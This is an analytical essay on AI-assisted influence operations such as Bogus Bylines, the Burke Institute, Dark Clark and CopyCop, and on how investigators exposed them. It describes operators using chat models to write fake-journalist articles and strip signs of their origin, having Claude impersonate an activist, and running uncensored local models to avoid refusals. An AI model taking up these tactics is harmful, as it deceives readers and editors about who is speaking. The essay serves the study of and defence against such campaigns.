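Many of the articles were opinion pieces about real events, and i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes their arguments as often nuanced. One examined the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into Israel's army. Another criticised the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir but expressed support for Israel's security. Others were more contentious, such as one alleging that Benjamin Netanyahu had pushed Donald Trump into war, and some may well contain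 false statements. But the main deception was about who wrote the articles, and a truth detector that judges only an article's body can't detect a false byline.

David Adlerstein, who publishes the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly paper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, received a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with articles for years. He found the column thoughtful and didn't check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. A quick search might have reassured him anyway, since Hoskins had earlier articles and profiles on several social networks, but these all came from the same operation and weren't independent evidence that he was real.

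Reports disagree about how many publications carried the articles. Syzov says "at least 20", but OpenAI itself said "roughly a dozen", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The lower figure is probably safer to use. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles, more than a fifth of the total.

OpenAI had blocked all the accounts by August 2026, according to Iran Journal, but the Florida column appeared in September and the latest article in October. The operators may have submitted these pieces before the block or switched to another model.

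Mina also describes an Iran-related case that Anthropic reported in September 2026. An operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and had it imitate his writing to people who didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. As with the invented journalists, the operator used real material to support a false identity.

### Copied research and a staged event

Six weeks before the Iranian case, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed research centre in Israel called the International Burke Institute. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts, including one about migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science, and found that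 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts that promoted the site, and told it to hide any signs that they were Russian. OpenAI's models had not produced the site's articles.

Together, the Burke Institute's copied articles made it look like a credible source for its sovereignty index and its polemical reports on Western countries, much as accurate statements in a mixed-truth article make a falsehood look credible. Each copied article could be entirely accurate, and a truth detector would be right to clear it.

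OpenAI's October report also covered "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators ran a think tank whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian group. They seem to have produced most of the think tank's original content themselves. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) compares this to a Russian operation from 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet, so the idea is older than chat models.

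According to their internal reports, the operators also posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed Bandera supporters from the country.

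The laboratory studies have no equivalent of this event. It actually took place, so a journalist could report it accurately. To uncover the deception, a reporter would have had to ask who had told the school to hold it.

### False stories among rewritten news

CopyCop, a network of websites posing as news outlets, is much closer to the laboratory pipelines. Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, identified it in March 2024. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes how the network used generative AI to copy and modify reports from legitimate media. Some articles still contained traces of the instructions to the model, so Recorded Future concluded that the operators had very likely given these reports a partisan slant.

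A slanted rewrite isn't necessarily a mixed-truth article, since it may contain no false statement.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's output at more than 19,000 articles a month. At the average prices Huang and colleagues measured in 2026, writing that many articles would cost about $275, and having an agent check them all about $3,400.

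Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that by 2025 the sites were publishing AI-generated articles in bulk and spreading targeted stories that people connected with the network had probably prepared. Recorded Future doesn't rule out that these people also used a model. If this account is right, people prepared the targeted stories and a model supplied the surrounding material, a different division of work from that in most experiments.

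Mixing true and false articles on one site creates a different problem from mixing truth and falsehood within an article. Suppose a site posts 199 accurate reports about Ashcombe and one invented story that the council has secretly sold the town's newly reopened library. Because the invented story is entirely false, it may be easier to detect than a report with one altered detail, as was the case for the newer models in MANYFAKE. But someone who judged the site by reading 20 of its 200 articles at random would have only a 10% chance of seeing the false one.

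The remedy also differs. Removing a mixed-truth article also removes its accurate statements, though readers can find them in the original report. Before blocking a whole site, a platform needs to be confident that the site is a front and not an honest local paper that made one bad mistake. The share of false articles isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the platform needs evidence about who runs the site.

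### DCWeekly before and after AI

CopyCop's output shows what a network can do with AI, but not how much the AI helped. Wack and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Generative propaganda* by studying DCWeekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed the site in December 2023.

The study covered nearly 23,000 articles. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site doubled its output and covered a wider range of subjects after it began using AI. Wack and colleagues report that, in a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

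This is some of the best evidence available because the articles came from a real operation. The survey also allowed a direct comparison of the two sets, which analysis of the site's output alone could not. The increase in output is harder to attribute to AI, because there was no comparison group and the site's budget, staff or goals may have changed at the same time. Wack and colleagues write only that the use of AI "coincided with" the changes in volume and breadth.

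Doubling the output doesn't necessarily double the influence either. As a rough approximation,

total influence = number of articles × readers per article × average effect per reader.

Doubling the number of articles, with the same effect per reader, doubles total influence only if each article still attracts as many readers. If the same audience is spread over twice as many articles, total influence doesn't change. Like the other persuasion experiments, the survey can't show how many readers DCWeekly gained.

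### How investigators exposed the operations

Most of the useful clues concerned accounts, sites and patterns of reuse:

| Clue | Operation | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ChatGPT in Persian | Bogus Bylines | The supposedly Western authors were a front |
| Location information on X and Instagram | Bogus Bylines | The "American" Hoskins had accounts linked to West Asia and Iran |
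| A familiar byline | Bogus Bylines | "Michael Harrison" had come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign |
| Copied articles with the wrong authors | Burke Institute | The experts had not written the research |
| The phrase "Svetofor coalition" for a German government | Burke Institute | Someone had machine-translated a Slavic word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname |
| Sites registered in batches | CopyCop | The supposedly separate outlets had a common operator |
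| Reports to superiors | Dark Clark | The operators had described their own methods |

Most of these clues would be just as useful if every article were true. Linking a group of sites to the same operator also gives investigators reason to distrust all of them without checking thousands of stories.

Investigators often use one clue to find another, and companies can also combine what they know. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI traced posts it found online to the ChatGPT accounts behind them, Ginzburg (2026) reports on the Israeli news site ynet. It then used the accounts to find the website. After OpenAI shared information about an earlier Iranian operation, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

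A single clue is usually weak evidence that a site is a front. Honest people use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and foreign journalists may write unidiomatic English. Suppose each of three clues is five times as common among fronts as among honest sites. If the clues are independent, finding all three multiplies the odds that a site is a front by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. But the real figure would be lower, because clues often occur together for innocent reasons. A journalist in exile, for example, might well use both a VPN and a translation program.

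Exposing an operation doesn't necessarily end it. Recorded Future published its first CopyCop report on 9 May 2024, and its later report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), found that the network registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May. The timing may be a coincidence, but the first report didn't deter the operators. By September 2025, Recorded Future had counted at least 300 CopyCop sites for that year.

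Cooperation may also have become harder in the United States. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with private companies about foreign influence operations.

### What investigators can't see

All of these cases come from operations that somebody discovered. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika studied nine operations and found that all had increasingly adopted AI and that they were often bad at using it. Most operations may be bad at using AI, but clumsy operators are also easier to catch, so the known cases could make the average operation look less competent than it is.

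AI companies can see operators preparing material, but only on their own systems. OpenAI could tell that its models had not written the Burke Institute's articles, but not whether another company's models had. Another Russian operation used other companies' AI tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

Operators can avoid AI companies by running a downloadable model on their own computers. Recorded Future identified two uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model that CopyCop was probably using to write articles. Such models are much less likely to refuse a request. Because no provider has accounts to investigate in these cases, evidence about the websites becomes more important.

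Identifying the people behind an operation is harder than showing that it is a front. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines resembled the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire, but could not name the firm, and an operation based in Iran is not necessarily run by the Iranian government. OpenAI also could not explain how the operators in Russia were connected with a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the Burke Institute. The institute has disputed reporting on OpenAI's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute's statement didn't address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

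Even operators' private reports are unreliable, because operators have reason to impress their employers. The Russian operators took credit for events they hadn't caused. The Iranian operators counted how many people had viewed the posts they commented under, rather than how many had seen their comments. OpenAI sensibly compared such claims with public evidence, but it is still the main source on what happened on its own systems.

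### Publication, reach and influence

OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means an operation spread only within a single community or platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, scored above 2. The Burke Institute scored at the lower end of 3, and the Iranian articles reached 4.

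Three reports about different operations can't establish a trend. The rating measures how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

The Iranian case does support a narrower conclusion, that placing articles in existing publications worked better for this operation than commenting on social media. Its comments scored only 2 and usually attracted a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. The articles did better because the publications already had readers, and some promoted the articles themselves. Middle East Monitor has nearly two million Facebook followers, though probably far fewer people read the articles.

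According to Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator quoted by Michigan Public (2024), AI helped the 2024 operations write and translate more, but distribution remained their main difficulty. That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that another campaign had reached a meaningful audience.

AI may still have indirectly helped the later Iranian operators distribute their articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson, told NPR that AI helped them write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. This is plausible, but nobody has compared how often editors accepted the articles before and after ChatGPT revised them. PeaceVoice's long relationship with the Florida paper may have mattered more than the quality of the writing.

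Influence campaigns can be a concern even if most of their articles have little effect. An investigator at the company Alethea told Axios that lower costs let more firms offer such campaigns. A campaign's operators can also keep publishing articles until one reaches the right audience. The school event in Peru went largely unnoticed until it provoked a politician in Poland. OpenAI considered that operation the widest-reaching it had found, although AI-generated fakes made up only a minority of the work.

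There is also considerable evidence that most of this material attracts little attention. The Burke Institute's social media posts typically had few views, although its operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. CopyCop's AI-generated articles spread little on social media in 2024. CopyCop later set up 94 websites aimed at Germany's federal election in February 2025, but Recorded Future judged that it and four other Russia-linked operations had very likely not changed voters' behaviour in any meaningful way. Although that assessment came before election day and relied on analysts' judgement, not an experiment, it is a reason not to treat the number of sites as a measure of influence.

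An operation may also do damage because people know about it. Markos Moulitsas founded Daily Kos, whose community section had carried articles by Hoskins. He said that the site's members already accused one another of being bots when they disagreed, and he feared that the discovery of a fake contributor would make this worse.
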